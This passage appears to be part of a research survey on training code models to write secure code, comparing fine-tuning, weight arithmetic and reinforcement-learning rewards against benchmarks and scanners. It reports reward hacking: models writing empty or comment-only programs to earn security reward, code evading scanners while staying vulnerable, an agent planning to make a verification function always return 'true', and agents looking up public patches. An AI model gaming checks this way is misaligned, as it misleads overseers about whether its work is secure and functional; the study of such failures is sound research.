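The 803 pairs come from SVEN, a method published by Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev in 2023. SVEN concentrates the training loss on the code that differs between the two versions in each pair. Without changing the model's weights, it learns a prefix, a set of numbers placed before the prompt that steers the model towards secure code. SafeCoder, published by the same group in 2024, changes the weights to make secure solutions more probable and vulnerable ones less probable. It also trains on general examples to preserve the model's other skills. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafeCoder's security data consists of only 465 examples, covering 23 weaknesses in six languages.

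Preference training compares the two versions directly. In the localized form that *Task Vectors* uses, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,(s^{+}-s^{-})-\gamma\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here s⁺ is the summed log-probability of the changed tokens in the secure version, divided by the length of the program, and s⁻ is the same for the vulnerable version. The constant β sets the scale and γ is a margin. The loss becomes small only when the model scores the secure version above the vulnerable one by more than the margin. A second, lightly weighted term keeps the unchanged tokens probable.

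Unlike imitation, preference training keeps pushing a model to write secure code more often than its training data does. When the researchers trained one copy of each model to prefer the secure versions of code and another to prefer the vulnerable ones, only 13% to 21% of the weights in the Qwen and DeepSeek models moved in the same direction in both copies.

### Grading both properties on the same programs

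The SVEN and SafeCoder papers measured security with CodeQL on one set of tasks and correctness on another. A tuned model could therefore write empty functions for the security tasks and still do well on both tests. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) checked for this in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* by grading both properties on the same programs. They later published the study as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026).

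Researchers applied SVEN and SafeCoder to five open models and tested them on 1,140 general Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They also tested two methods that do not retrain the model: CodeGuard+, which restricts the tokens the model can generate, and PromSec, which rewrites the prompt. A program counted as a success only if it passed all its unit tests and none of three static analyzers flagged it. On this measure, every method except CodeGuard+ did significantly worse than the original models. CodeGuard+ improved the results of two models, but the researchers had specified which weaknesses it should avoid.

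The next table covers programs that worked and passed the scanners before tuning. It gives the share that still passed the scanners after tuning but no longer worked.

| Model | After SVEN | After SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 69% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 84% |
| StarCoder-1B | 68% | 53% |

These programs had no flagged flaws, so changing them gained nothing. Some of the losses may be due to chance, because a model can also get a program wrong just by writing it a second time.

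Dai and colleagues then read the DeepSeek-Coder programs that had changed from working but insecure to broken but apparently secure. SVEN had produced 69 of these and SafeCoder 20. In about three quarters of SVEN's cases and 60% of SafeCoder's, the model had left out the code that contained the vulnerability. Another six of SVEN's were junk, such as one word repeated over and over. Five of SafeCoder's 20 were still vulnerable, but the scanners had missed the flaw.

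According to the abstract of the published version, many techniques degrade the original model's performance by more than 50%. The clearest example in the results is PromSec, which more than halved the joint pass rate for two models. The researchers also ran a second benchmark of 1,201 tasks, but GPT-4o solved only 9% of them, which leaves little room to compare methods.

### How much the scanners missed

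Dai and colleagues report that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. That figure probably understates the problem. CodeQL rated nearly 100% of the BigCodeBench programs secure, including those from untuned models, while the other two scanners, Bearer and Bandit, scored most models about 25 points lower. Comparing the scanners still cannot reveal vulnerabilities that all three miss.

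The researchers got a more direct estimate by reading a small sample of programs themselves. They reported results for 42 programs from a Mistral model tuned with SVEN and judged half of them vulnerable.

| Scanner | Vulnerable programs flagged (of 21) | Secure programs flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 21 | 21 |

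CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. The three static analyzers together could have caught at most 14. The two language models caught nearly all 21, but only because they flagged almost every program.

A stricter scanner is not always more accurate. In one set of outputs, Bearer flagged weak cryptographic functions 200 times, more than any other problem. Some of these cases may be harmless, like the vehicle listing numbers in Improta and colleagues' data-cleaning experiment.

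### Adding and subtracting weights

*Task Vectors* tests a method called SecVecCoder, which edits a model's weights by arithmetic. The researchers first train two copies of a model with the preference loss, one towards secure code and one towards vulnerable code. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives two task vectors, which record how every weight changed. The final model is

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{secure}} - 1.5\,\tau_{\text{insecure}},$$

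so it adds what the first copy learned and moves away from what the second one learned. Once the developer has made this change, the model runs as it did before.

The researchers graded function and security on the same programs, using 17 tasks built around the nine kinds of weakness in the training pairs. They drew 100 programs per task at a temperature of 0.1. These are the joint pass rates for five of their six models:

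| Model | Original | SVEN | SafeCoder | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 66.5% | 75.8% | 77.9% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.0% | 64.0% | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 57.6% | 49.4% | 69.4% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 66.1% | 75.5% | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 61.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% | 74.8% |

SecVecCoder's security gains did not come from breaking the code's functionality. The larger Qwen model's functional pass rate rose from 81% to 97%, and the largest drop among these five models was less than 4 points.

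The size of the gains is less certain. With 17 tasks, each task counts for about 6 points, so the improvement in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B equals less than half a task. The researchers also appear to have chosen the factor of 1.5 because it worked best on these same 17 tasks, which would make the method look better than it is. Security was graded with CodeQL, although with a check specific to the weakness in each task.

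SVEN and SafeCoder look much better in *Task Vectors* than in Dai and colleagues' study. The tasks explain much of the difference. Each of the 17 tasks in *Task Vectors* gives the model a chance to make a mistake that the training pairs covered, whereas general programming tasks offer few such chances. Both studies found damage to function. In *Task Vectors*, SVEN and SafeCoder each lowered the functional pass rate in four of the five models in the table, but the code that still worked was usually secure often enough to offset the loss. On general tasks, tuning still damages function, and there is less security to gain. A developer who tunes a model for all kinds of programming therefore needs to test it on ordinary tasks as well as risky ones.

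### Training a few selected neurons

Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GoodVibe*, try to limit the damage by changing very little of the model. A neuron here is one output of a layer, together with the weights that feed it. They first show the model pieces of code and ask whether each is secure. For every neuron, they calculate how strongly a small change in its weights would affect the model's error on this question:

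$$\text{score}_i = \text{average of } \left|\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\theta_i}\right|.$$

The method selects the 50 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, groups similar ones so that they share updates, freezes the rest of the model and fine-tunes on secure answers. This trains about 1.9 million parameters in an average model, compared with 9 billion for full fine-tuning.

Thang and colleagues fine-tuned six open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on a public set of 4,656 pairs of secure and insecure programs. The average share of programs rated secure rose from 35.1% to 87.5% in C++ and from 59.3% to 76.0% in Java. Scores on three general tests and one coding test fell by about 1% on average. The researchers did not run the programs they graded for security, so they did not measure how many were both secure and working correctly.

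One example prompt in the paper asks for a C++ program that uses `strcpy`, a function that copies text without checking its length, on a string "that will cause a buffer overflow". The paper presents this as an ordinary request that leaves security out, and credits the tuned model with adding a length check. But the prompt explicitly asks for the flaw, so a secure answer has to depart from the request. If many test prompts are like this one, the low scores before fine-tuning partly reflect models following instructions.

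Thang and colleagues had trained the grader, a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters, to label code safe or unsafe. In their check, it caught 95% of unsafe programs and wrongly flagged just under 16% of safe ones. At that error rate, a perfectly secure model would score about 84%, yet several of the fully fine-tuned models scored above 95%. Either the grader makes fewer mistakes on these programs, or fine-tuning taught the models a style of code that the grader tends to label safe.

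The evidence that security depends on a few special neurons is also mixed. Training randomly chosen neurons instead lowered the scores by 24.0% in C++ and 14.9% in Java. Even if these are percentage points, training random neurons produced more than half of the C++ improvement, though almost none of the Java improvement.

Adding "write code in a secure manner" to the prompt takes much less work than fine-tuning and did nearly as well in Java. It raised the untuned models' average from 59.3% to 75.0%, a point below the tuned models without that instruction. In C++ it raised the average only to 51.6%. The Java result suggests that the untuned models could already take many of the precautions and that fine-tuning mainly made them do so without being prompted to.

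### Repairs that introduce new weaknesses

In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues compared fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt. They used ten unfinished programs, each built around one weakness, in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. For each language, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on just 54 secure examples. They graded security with CodeQL, and the first author also inspected the programs by hand.

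Fine-tuning did best overall. Depending on the model, it reduced the total number of weaknesses, weighted by severity, by 76% to 83%. The best prompting method, in which the model first writes its own security instructions, reduced it by 53% to 69%. The next table averages the fine-tuning results over the four models.

| Language | Reduction in programs with a weakness | Functional tests passed before | Functional tests passed after |
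|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 80% | 92% | 90% |
| JavaScript | 51% | 95% | 85% |
| Java | 41% | 90% | 94% |
| Go | 87% | 86% | 71% |

Go had both the largest security gain and the largest loss of function. The paper doesn't report what share of programs were both working and secure, but its other figures put limits on that share. About 51% of the original Go programs had a weakness, so at most 49% could have been both working and secure. After fine-tuning, about 7% had a weakness. If 71% of the tuned programs worked, then at least 64% were both working and secure, even if every program with a weakness worked. The share therefore probably rose despite the loss of function, and the same calculation gives an increase in the other three languages. The calculation is approximate because the paper counts tests passed rather than programs that passed all their tests, and because a language model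 wrote the tests.

Some repairs introduced new weaknesses. This happened in 8% to 15% of cases after fine-tuning and in 18% to 28% when the prompt listed general security rules, where a case is one unfinished program in one language. For example, a model told to check its input may use a text pattern that an attacker can make very slow to match. One model added logging while repairing other flaws, which made the code vulnerable to log injection, a weakness that even newer models rarely avoid.

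The least effective prompt contained an insecure program and an instruction not to write code like it. In JavaScript, this prompt slightly increased the number of weaknesses on average. Sun and colleagues' results on nearby insecure code are consistent with this.

### Weaknesses and languages outside the training set

The 54 training examples in each language were secure solutions to the same ten unfinished programs that Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues used for testing, so a model could do well by remembering the solutions. To check for this, the researchers wrote three new programs with weaknesses that the training had covered. Most of the benefit carried over, although unevenly. GPT-4.1's severity score improved by 83% on the new Python programs, compared with 74% on the corresponding original ones, while DeepSeek's improvement in Java fell from 79% to 61%.

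Fine-tuning on real repairs seems to help less. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite a 2024 preprint by Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on fixes for known vulnerabilities and improved secure code generation by about 6.4% in C and 5.4% in C++. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but real fixes are presumably less similar to the test tasks than examples written for those tasks.

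*Task Vectors* went further and tested SecVecCoder on 12 tasks with four kinds of weakness that were absent from the 803 pairs. The joint pass rate rose in all six models, by between 2 and 39 points. Much of that gain came from function rather than security:

| Model | Working programs | Share of working programs that are secure | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 80% → 100% | 92% → 92% | 73% → 92% |
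| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 42% → 81% | 88% → 94% | 37% → 76% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 63% → 83% | 91% → 99% | 58% → 82% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 68% → 83% | 76% → 83% | 51% → 69% |

The smaller Qwen model's whole gain came from writing more programs that work. Fine-tuning may just have taught the models to answer in the test's format. In the other three models, the working code also became somewhat more secure, which is better evidence of transfer. But some of the "unseen" tasks closely resemble tasks covered in training. One asks for the value at an array position that the user chooses, where the danger is reading past the end. That task is officially in a different category from the out-of-bounds reads in the training pairs, but it requires the same precaution.

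Whether these security gains transfer between programming languages is largely untested. GoodVibe raised the share of programs rated secure from 27% to 54% in Swift and from 40% to 54% in Go, but Thang and colleagues seem to have trained on examples in those languages too. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues trained a separate model for each language, and the tasks in *Task Vectors* use the same languages as its training pairs.

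Tessa and colleagues found that the measured gains of methods such as SVEN and SafeCoder shrink when the prompt's wording changes, even on familiar weaknesses.

### Whether the repair lasts

Developers often train a model again after improving its security. A company might fine-tune it on its own code, for example. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, which suggests that secure habits might wear off in the same way. An experiment in *SoK* (2025) provides more direct evidence because it measured code, and it found that training on online comments made models' code more vulnerable. But it started with ordinary released models, not ones already tuned for security. The models in this section's security results had no further training after their security tuning, so the results do not show how long the gains would last.

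The theory of imitation predicts that whether a security-tuned model stays secure after further fine-tuning depends on the new data. If a company fine-tunes the model on code where only 30% of database lookups use placeholders, the model should drift back towards using them 30% of the time in similar situations. If the company's code contains no database lookups, the training loss doesn't directly favor using placeholders or omitting them. The habit of using them could still weaken, because fine-tuning on other code can change weights that the model also uses to write lookups.

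GoodVibe's results suggest that the gains can be fragile. The average C++ score was 60.5% after one pass through the training data, 87.5% after two and 76.0% after three, even though the third pass used the same secure examples. Thang and colleagues suggest that overfitting caused the drop. If more training on secure code can lower the score by 11.5 points, further training on ordinary code could plausibly lower it more.

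Task vectors might restore security with little compute. They are stored differences between sets of weights, so a developer could add them again after each later round of training. They might work less well once the model has changed, which the developer could check by measuring the joint pass rate before and after adding them.

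## Restoring security by changing the reward

Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy secure programs that already exist. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model writes, so developers can include security in the score and let the model search for secure solutions. This fails if the score rewards something other than secure, working code, or if the model never writes such code during training.

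### What the score pays for

Most methods add a functional score and a security score:

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{func}} + \lambda\,r_{\text{sec}}$$

The functional score is usually the share of tests that the program passes. The security score is 1 if a checker finds no problems and lower if it finds any. λ sets how much the security score counts.

With λ = 0.5, a username lookup that works but pastes the name into its query earns 0.5. An empty file also earns 0.5, because it fails every test but contains nothing for a checker to flag. Multiplying the two scores instead gives both programs zero. Another option is a gate, which rewards security only if the program passes every test.

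| Program | Weighted sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Works but is insecure | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Empty file | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Secure, but passes only 60% of tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

All three rewards are highest for code that both works and is secure. If a model has difficulty writing such code, the weighted sum lets it leave out the risky operation and make up for the lower functionality score with a higher security score. The product gives no reward for empty files, but it also gives none for working code until the model produces a secure version. Only the gate ranks a working but insecure program above a secure but broken one, which may not be what a developer wants.

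*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that a model rewarded only for code quality, with no functional score, learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. This happened in experiments with a method called REAL (Yao et al., 2025).

When a reward combines function and security, a program can receive part of it without working. In a small trial, *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on programming-competition problems, giving function a weight of 0.6 and security, as judged by the static analyzer Bandit, a weight of 0.4. Before reinforcement learning, the model passed no test on any of the 20 evaluation problems, yet its average reward was 0.40, exactly the reward for code with a full security score and a functional score of zero.

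The pilot cannot show a security gain, because Bandit flagged nothing in any model's output before or after training. Competition problems seldom involve security decisions. Broken code may also have helped the scores, because Bandit cannot analyze a program it cannot parse. When Sijwali and Saha compared three larger models on similar problems, the model with the cleanest output (99.7%) wrote valid Python only 20% of the time, and the model that solved the most problems had the least clean output (96.3%).

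### Secure answers too rare to reward

Many of these methods compare programs within a group. The model writes, say, eight programs for the same task, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the model writes a secure program with probability p, the chance that a group contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^8,$$

which is 94% if p is 30%, but only 8% if p is 1%. In the other 92% of groups, all eight programs are insecure, and an accurate security score is the same for all of them, so it gives the model nothing to learn from. One success can have a large effect. If seven programs work but are insecure and the eighth is also secure, the weighted sum gives seven scores of 0.5 and one of 1, which puts the secure program more than two and a half standard deviations above the average.

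Reinforcement learning is therefore much better at making a known precaution more common than at teaching a new one, as the abstention trials also suggested. For tasks where the model almost never succeeds, developers can first raise p by fine-tuning, or find another source of training signal.

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.5, a 35-billion-parameter coding agent, on 1,648 examples that included coding, planning for security risks and writing security tests. They then trained one copy further with reinforcement learning. The reward was 0.5 for code that worked but failed the security tests, 1 for code that also passed them, and negative for worse outcomes.

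Another copy of the model learned from hints that described the danger in each task. The model attempted each task without the hint, and the researchers then calculated the probabilities it would have given each next token if the prompt had included the hint. Training moved the probabilities without the hint towards those with it. The model can learn from every attempt this way, even if none of them is secure.

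| Version | New web back ends: works | New web back ends: works and secure | Existing projects: works | Existing projects: works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.7% | 18.5% | 58.3% | 13.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 47.7% | 32.2% | 62.0% | 12.7% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 51.0% | 33.9% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Fine-tuned, then hints | 46.8% | 32.9% | 60.0% | 15.3% |

Reinforcement learning did slightly better than hints on web back ends, where about 30% of training attempts earned the full reward, and slightly worse on existing projects, where about 15% did. This fits the argument about rare successes, but the differences are only 1 to 1.3 points. Fine-tuning produced most of the large gain on web back ends, and reinforcement learning added less than 2 points.

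A model that averages 15% can also fail every time on some weaknesses. During reinforcement learning, no attempt at the unsafe file upload tasks (CWE-434) earned the full reward. The model trained on hints did better on these tasks, perhaps because hints about path traversal, a similar weakness, were especially detailed.

Some of the improvement carried over to weaknesses that the training tasks did not cover. On 78 such tasks from SusVibes, the benchmark built from past vulnerabilities in real projects, the original model solved 6 securely. The fine-tuned model solved 10, the one trained with reinforcement learning 12 and the one trained with hints 15. The model trained with hints also produced more working solutions (30, up from 16), but half of them were still insecure.

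### Learned detectors and rewards for single tokens

Running security tests during training requires someone to write them for every task. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for tests with SecCoderX. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect vulnerabilities and used it to score programs written for 24,000 synthetic requests. Each request was paired with the weakness it was likely to provoke, so the detector could check for that weakness. On four sets of labeled code, the detector found 81% of the vulnerable samples on average, but about four in ten of its alarms were false.

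SecCoderX doesn't run functional tests either. It instead compares each program with the one that the original model wrote for the same request, on the assumption that a secure version should look similar. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1+r_{\text{ast}}).$$

The format term is 1 if the model marks its code correctly. The vulnerability term is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerabilities and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, and falls to −2 for larger changes. The last term, r_ast, measures from 0 to 1 how closely the code's structure matches the original's.

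Suppose the original program is insecure. Repeating it earns 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. A version that passes the detector, has a similar length and matches 80% of the structure earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. An empty program also passes the detector, but its length term is −2 and it matches none of the structure, so it earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. The product in the last term turns the security bonus into a penalty when the model earns it by deleting code. But a program that passes the detector and has the right length and structure earns the full reward even if it does not work.

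Wu and colleagues trained three models and scored each program by the share of functional tests it passed, or zero if it was insecure. On CyberSecEval, which has no functional tests, another language model judged whether the code did what the task required.

| Model | CWEval, which runs attacks | CyberSecEval, which looks for insecure patterns |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 19.0% → 18.1% | 21.0% → 25.8% |
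| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 30.4% → 34.3% | 26.5% → 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.9% → 34.3% | 32.0% → 37.3% |

The paper describes this as an improvement of about 10%, which is relative to the starting scores. The average absolute gain was 2 to 3.5 points, and it was less consistent on the benchmark that runs attacks. SecCoderX still did better than SafeCoder, the fine-tuning method from the previous section, which lowered the average for all three models.

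When the researchers removed the length term, the 7B model's combined score fell by 2.3 points. Removing the structure term raised the score by 0.5 points, because the gain in security slightly outweighed the loss in functionality. A model may sometimes have to reorganize a program to make it secure, and the structure term discourages that.

Rewards for whole programs, like plain fine-tuning, apply to every token, although only a few may affect security. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore had a stronger model mark the tokens that implement a protection. Their method, SRCode, gives each marked token a fixed bonus. If the stronger model finds a vulnerability, SRCode divides a penalty equally among all the tokens.

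Joint pass rates on CWEval's C and C++ tasks show how each step affected Qwen2.5-Coder 7B:

| Training | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning only | 26.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with token rewards | 38.5% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered the joint rate with or without fine-tuning, while token rewards raised it. But CWEval has only 52 tasks in C and C++, so the full method's gain over the original model is about five tasks, and the apparent harm from ordinary reinforcement learning is one. SRCode also raised the model's Python results from 45.0% to 54.2% and did not make it worse at general programming. Quan and colleagues note that training quality depends on what the stronger model knows about security.

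### Judging what a program does

SecCoderX and SRCode both depend on a model that reads source code and decides whether it is secure. To do this reliably, the model has to predict how the program would behave on inputs nobody has tried. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed FALCON, a system that instead runs attacks and judges the result.

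To test the username lookup, FALCON's attacker component might write a script that calls the function with `' OR TRUE; --` as the name. The script does not specify an expected result. FALCON runs the script in an isolated environment and records the query that reaches the database. The program is vulnerable if the attack string appears inside the SQL itself, but this attack has failed if the string arrives as a separate value.

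FALCON has 21 automatic detectors of this kind and also counts certain crashes as violations. In the repair experiments described below, a language model judges any recordings that remain unclear.

The attacker is also a language model and can produce false evidence. For example, its script might replace the function it was supposed to attack, or read a secret file itself and report a leak. FALCON rejects such scripts and checks that the program under test caused the recorded behavior. In trials on SusVibes, these checks discarded 11% of about 24,500 scripts.

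Judging a recorded run is much easier than judging source code. Le and colleagues compared methods on programs from CWEval, using attack inputs with known correct verdicts.

| Method | Vulnerable cases flagged | Secure cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, reading the source | 33.58% | 17.95% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the source | 71.95% | 50.43% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the recorded run | 99.82% | 23.92% |
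| FALCON's automatic checks on the recorded run | 97.38% | 2.33% |

These error rates affect how strongly a reward favors secure programs. If CodeQL supplied the security score, a secure program would get full marks about 82% of the time and an insecure one about 66% of the time. With λ = 0.5, making a program secure would raise its expected reward by only 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.66) = 0.08, about as much as passing one more functional test out of six. With the error rates of FALCON's automatic checks, the same change would add about 0.48.

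That comparison overstates FALCON's advantage, because the test supplied inputs known to expose the flaws, whereas in ordinary use the attacker has to find them. Even if the attacks triggered only half of the flaws, making a program secure would still raise the reward by about 0.23, nearly three times as much as under CodeQL.

### Six rewards compared

Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, varying only the security score between runs. One version came from the static analyzer in REAL, one from FALCON, and one from SecCodePRM, a model trained to rate the security of code. Three more versions each averaged two of these scores. Every run used the weighted sum with λ = 0.5 and 655 training tasks. They repeated each run with three random starting points and measured the joint pass rate on 164 held-out tasks, with tests that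 no reward had used.

| Security score | Joint pass rate, 3B | Joint pass rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer (REAL) | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| Learned model (SecCodePRM) | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| Static analyzer and learned model | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and static analyzer | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON and learned model | 51.95% | 77.26% |

Training reward rose steadily in all six settings, so anyone who looked only at the reward would have concluded that every method was working. In the 3B model, the joint pass rate under both the static analyzer and the learned model eventually fell while the reward kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization. The theorem about omitted attributes concerns rewards that leave a property out entirely, but these rewards included security as far as the checker could detect it.

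The scanner's count of vulnerable programs can improve while the joint pass rate gets worse. Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 programs are vulnerable and the scanner detects 10 of them. Training can bring the scanner's count to zero by fixing those 10, which leaves 20 vulnerable programs and no further reward for fixing them. It can also bring the count to zero by rewriting the 10 in a form that the scanner misses, which leaves all 30 vulnerable. If the rewriting also breaks some working code, the joint pass rate falls.

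FALCON alone did better than either of the other scores, by about 10 points or more at both model sizes. The comparison was fair to REAL in one respect, since the researchers used REAL's own code and training data. Combining the two weaker scores did not help, perhaps because both judge source code and miss some of the same flaws, but adding either one to FALCON did. The static analyzer helped more at 3B and the learned model helped more at 7B, and the reason for the change is unclear from the experiment.

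FALCON's result is more surprising because the researchers simplified the method for training. Writing new attacks at every step would have been impractical, so an 8-billion-parameter model wrote a fixed set for each task in advance, based on the untrained model's solutions. A program received the full security score unless one of those attacks clearly succeeded, even if no valid attack had reached it. Many insecure programs may therefore have escaped penalty. Le and colleagues chose this rule because false alarms would lower the scores of correct code and push the model towards defensive programs that work less well.

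If the set of attacks is fixed, a model can also learn to resist only those attacks. The gains on held-out tasks are evidence against this, but those tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, so they may involve many of the same weaknesses.

### A gate does not make up for a weak checker

Kadam, who developed none of these methods, tested a stricter reward on two Gemma 4 models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. A program earned the reward only if it passed its tests and static analyzers found no problems in it. Unlike models trained with REAL's quality-only reward, these models did not learn to write empty programs.

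He had the trained and original models each write four answers per task. A filter then discarded answers that failed the tests in the prompt and chose the remaining one with the fewest analyzer warnings. Training reduced the share of answers with a flagged security issue from 35.6% to 27.7% in the larger model, and from 38.3% to 28.9% in the smaller one. But on CWEval and BaxBench, which run attacks, the joint pass rates changed by between −1.9 and +2.8 points, all within the margin of error.

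The CWEval result could still hide an improvement of several points, since its margin of error was 7 to 8 points. The margin on BaxBench was only about 4 points. For comparison, choosing from four answers instead of accepting the first raised the untrained larger model's BaxBench score from 33.0% to 40.1%.

Kadam found a similar pattern when he tested 29 published methods for improving security, including prompts and repair tools, on the larger Gemma model. Compared with choosing the best of several answers, 23 of the methods produced fewer warnings from a pattern-based detector, but only 6 had a higher joint pass rate on CWEval. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

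A gate also depends on functional tests that are hard to cheat. Kadam cites an agent in training that planned to make a verification function always return "true". If a model can pass the tests without doing the task, the gate gives the full reward to code that does nothing useful.

### Progress that a repair loop reports

The same problem can arise without any training. In a repair loop, a model writes a program, a checker reports what is wrong, and the model revises the program until it passes. The model's weights stay the same, but each round still selects for code that passes the checker.

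Le and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini for up to five rounds on CWEval's 119 tasks, with four sources of feedback. They kept the benchmark's own tests hidden from all four.

| Feedback | Change in programs that the checker rated secure | Change in held-out joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| A model that reads the source | +16.0 points | 0.0 points |
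| A model that writes security tests with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON's feedback, the joint pass rate rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. The improvement with CodeQL's feedback was smaller but real, and slightly larger than CodeQL itself measured, so an incomplete checker does not always lead to overoptimization. Such a checker may flag too few problems for its feedback to have much effect, good or bad.

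According to the model that read the source, the code improved by 16 points, but the number of working, secure programs stayed at 72. The model's feedback did change the code, since the number of successful programs rose by six in Python and fell by four in C++ and two in Go.

Both FALCON and the model that wrote complete security tests ran the code, but a complete test also needs an expected result. If the model that writes the test is wrong about what a correct program should do, the repair loop will change correct code to match the error. FALCON's attacker has to supply only a hostile input, so it has fewer ways to be wrong.

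FALCON also raised the joint pass rates of two other GPT-5.4 models on CWEval, and of all three models on SecCodeBench-V2, by 22 to 25 points. But Le and colleagues did not compare FALCON with using the same amount of computing to make fresh attempts and keep the best one. Kadam recommends this comparison for any method that calls a model many times.

### Whole projects and untried attacks

The gains were much smaller when coding agents worked on entire projects. Le and colleagues tested four models in three agent programs on the 186 SusVibes tasks. FALCON's feedback raised the share of tasks solved securely by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, when averaged over the agent programs.

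The agent OpenCode, running GPT-5.4, produced working code for 93.01% of the tasks, but only 28.49% of the tasks had working code that also passed the security tests. FALCON raised the secure share to 32.80%, or eight more tasks, which left a gap of about 61 points between working code and secure code. The same model in a different agent, SWE-agent, had a much narrower gap because it solved only 54% of the tasks. OpenCode's working code was no more likely to be secure, with 31% of its working solutions passing the security tests compared with 33% of SWE-agent's.

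A likely reason for the smaller gains is that attacks are harder to find in a large project, where the danger may depend on a configuration file, an earlier login or several functions working together. FALCON counts a program as secure if no valid attack on it succeeds, so a weak attacker makes code look safer. One test compared attackers on the same CWEval programs, written by GPT-5.4. Attacks from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, exposed an apparent flaw in 17% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 found one in 20% when it could make only one attack per task, and in 40% when it could make 10 to 20.

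Hand-written security tests have similar weaknesses. *AuraForge* (2026), a project that generates security tests for training agents, describes tests that try only one input or never observe the dangerous behavior, which can pass an insecure program. It also describes tests that require a detail of one particular fix, which can fail a secure program.

SusVibes scores can also be misleading because the projects are public, so an agent can find the original patch online and solve a task without knowing how to write the secure code. Wang and colleagues noticed that agents often searched for these patches, and blocked this in their own evaluation.

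It is unclear how these rewards would affect the strongest models. The largest model trained in these trials has 35 billion parameters, and in nearly all of them the researchers were testing their own method. Larger models probably write secure answers more often, which would give reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. They may also be better at finding insecure code that passes a checker. In Le and colleagues' experiment, the weaker rewards did less damage at 7B than at 3B, but two small models are too few to establish a trend.

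When Kadam tested leading models from October 2026 on SusVibes, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, every one still had a security gap of 38 to 44 points.
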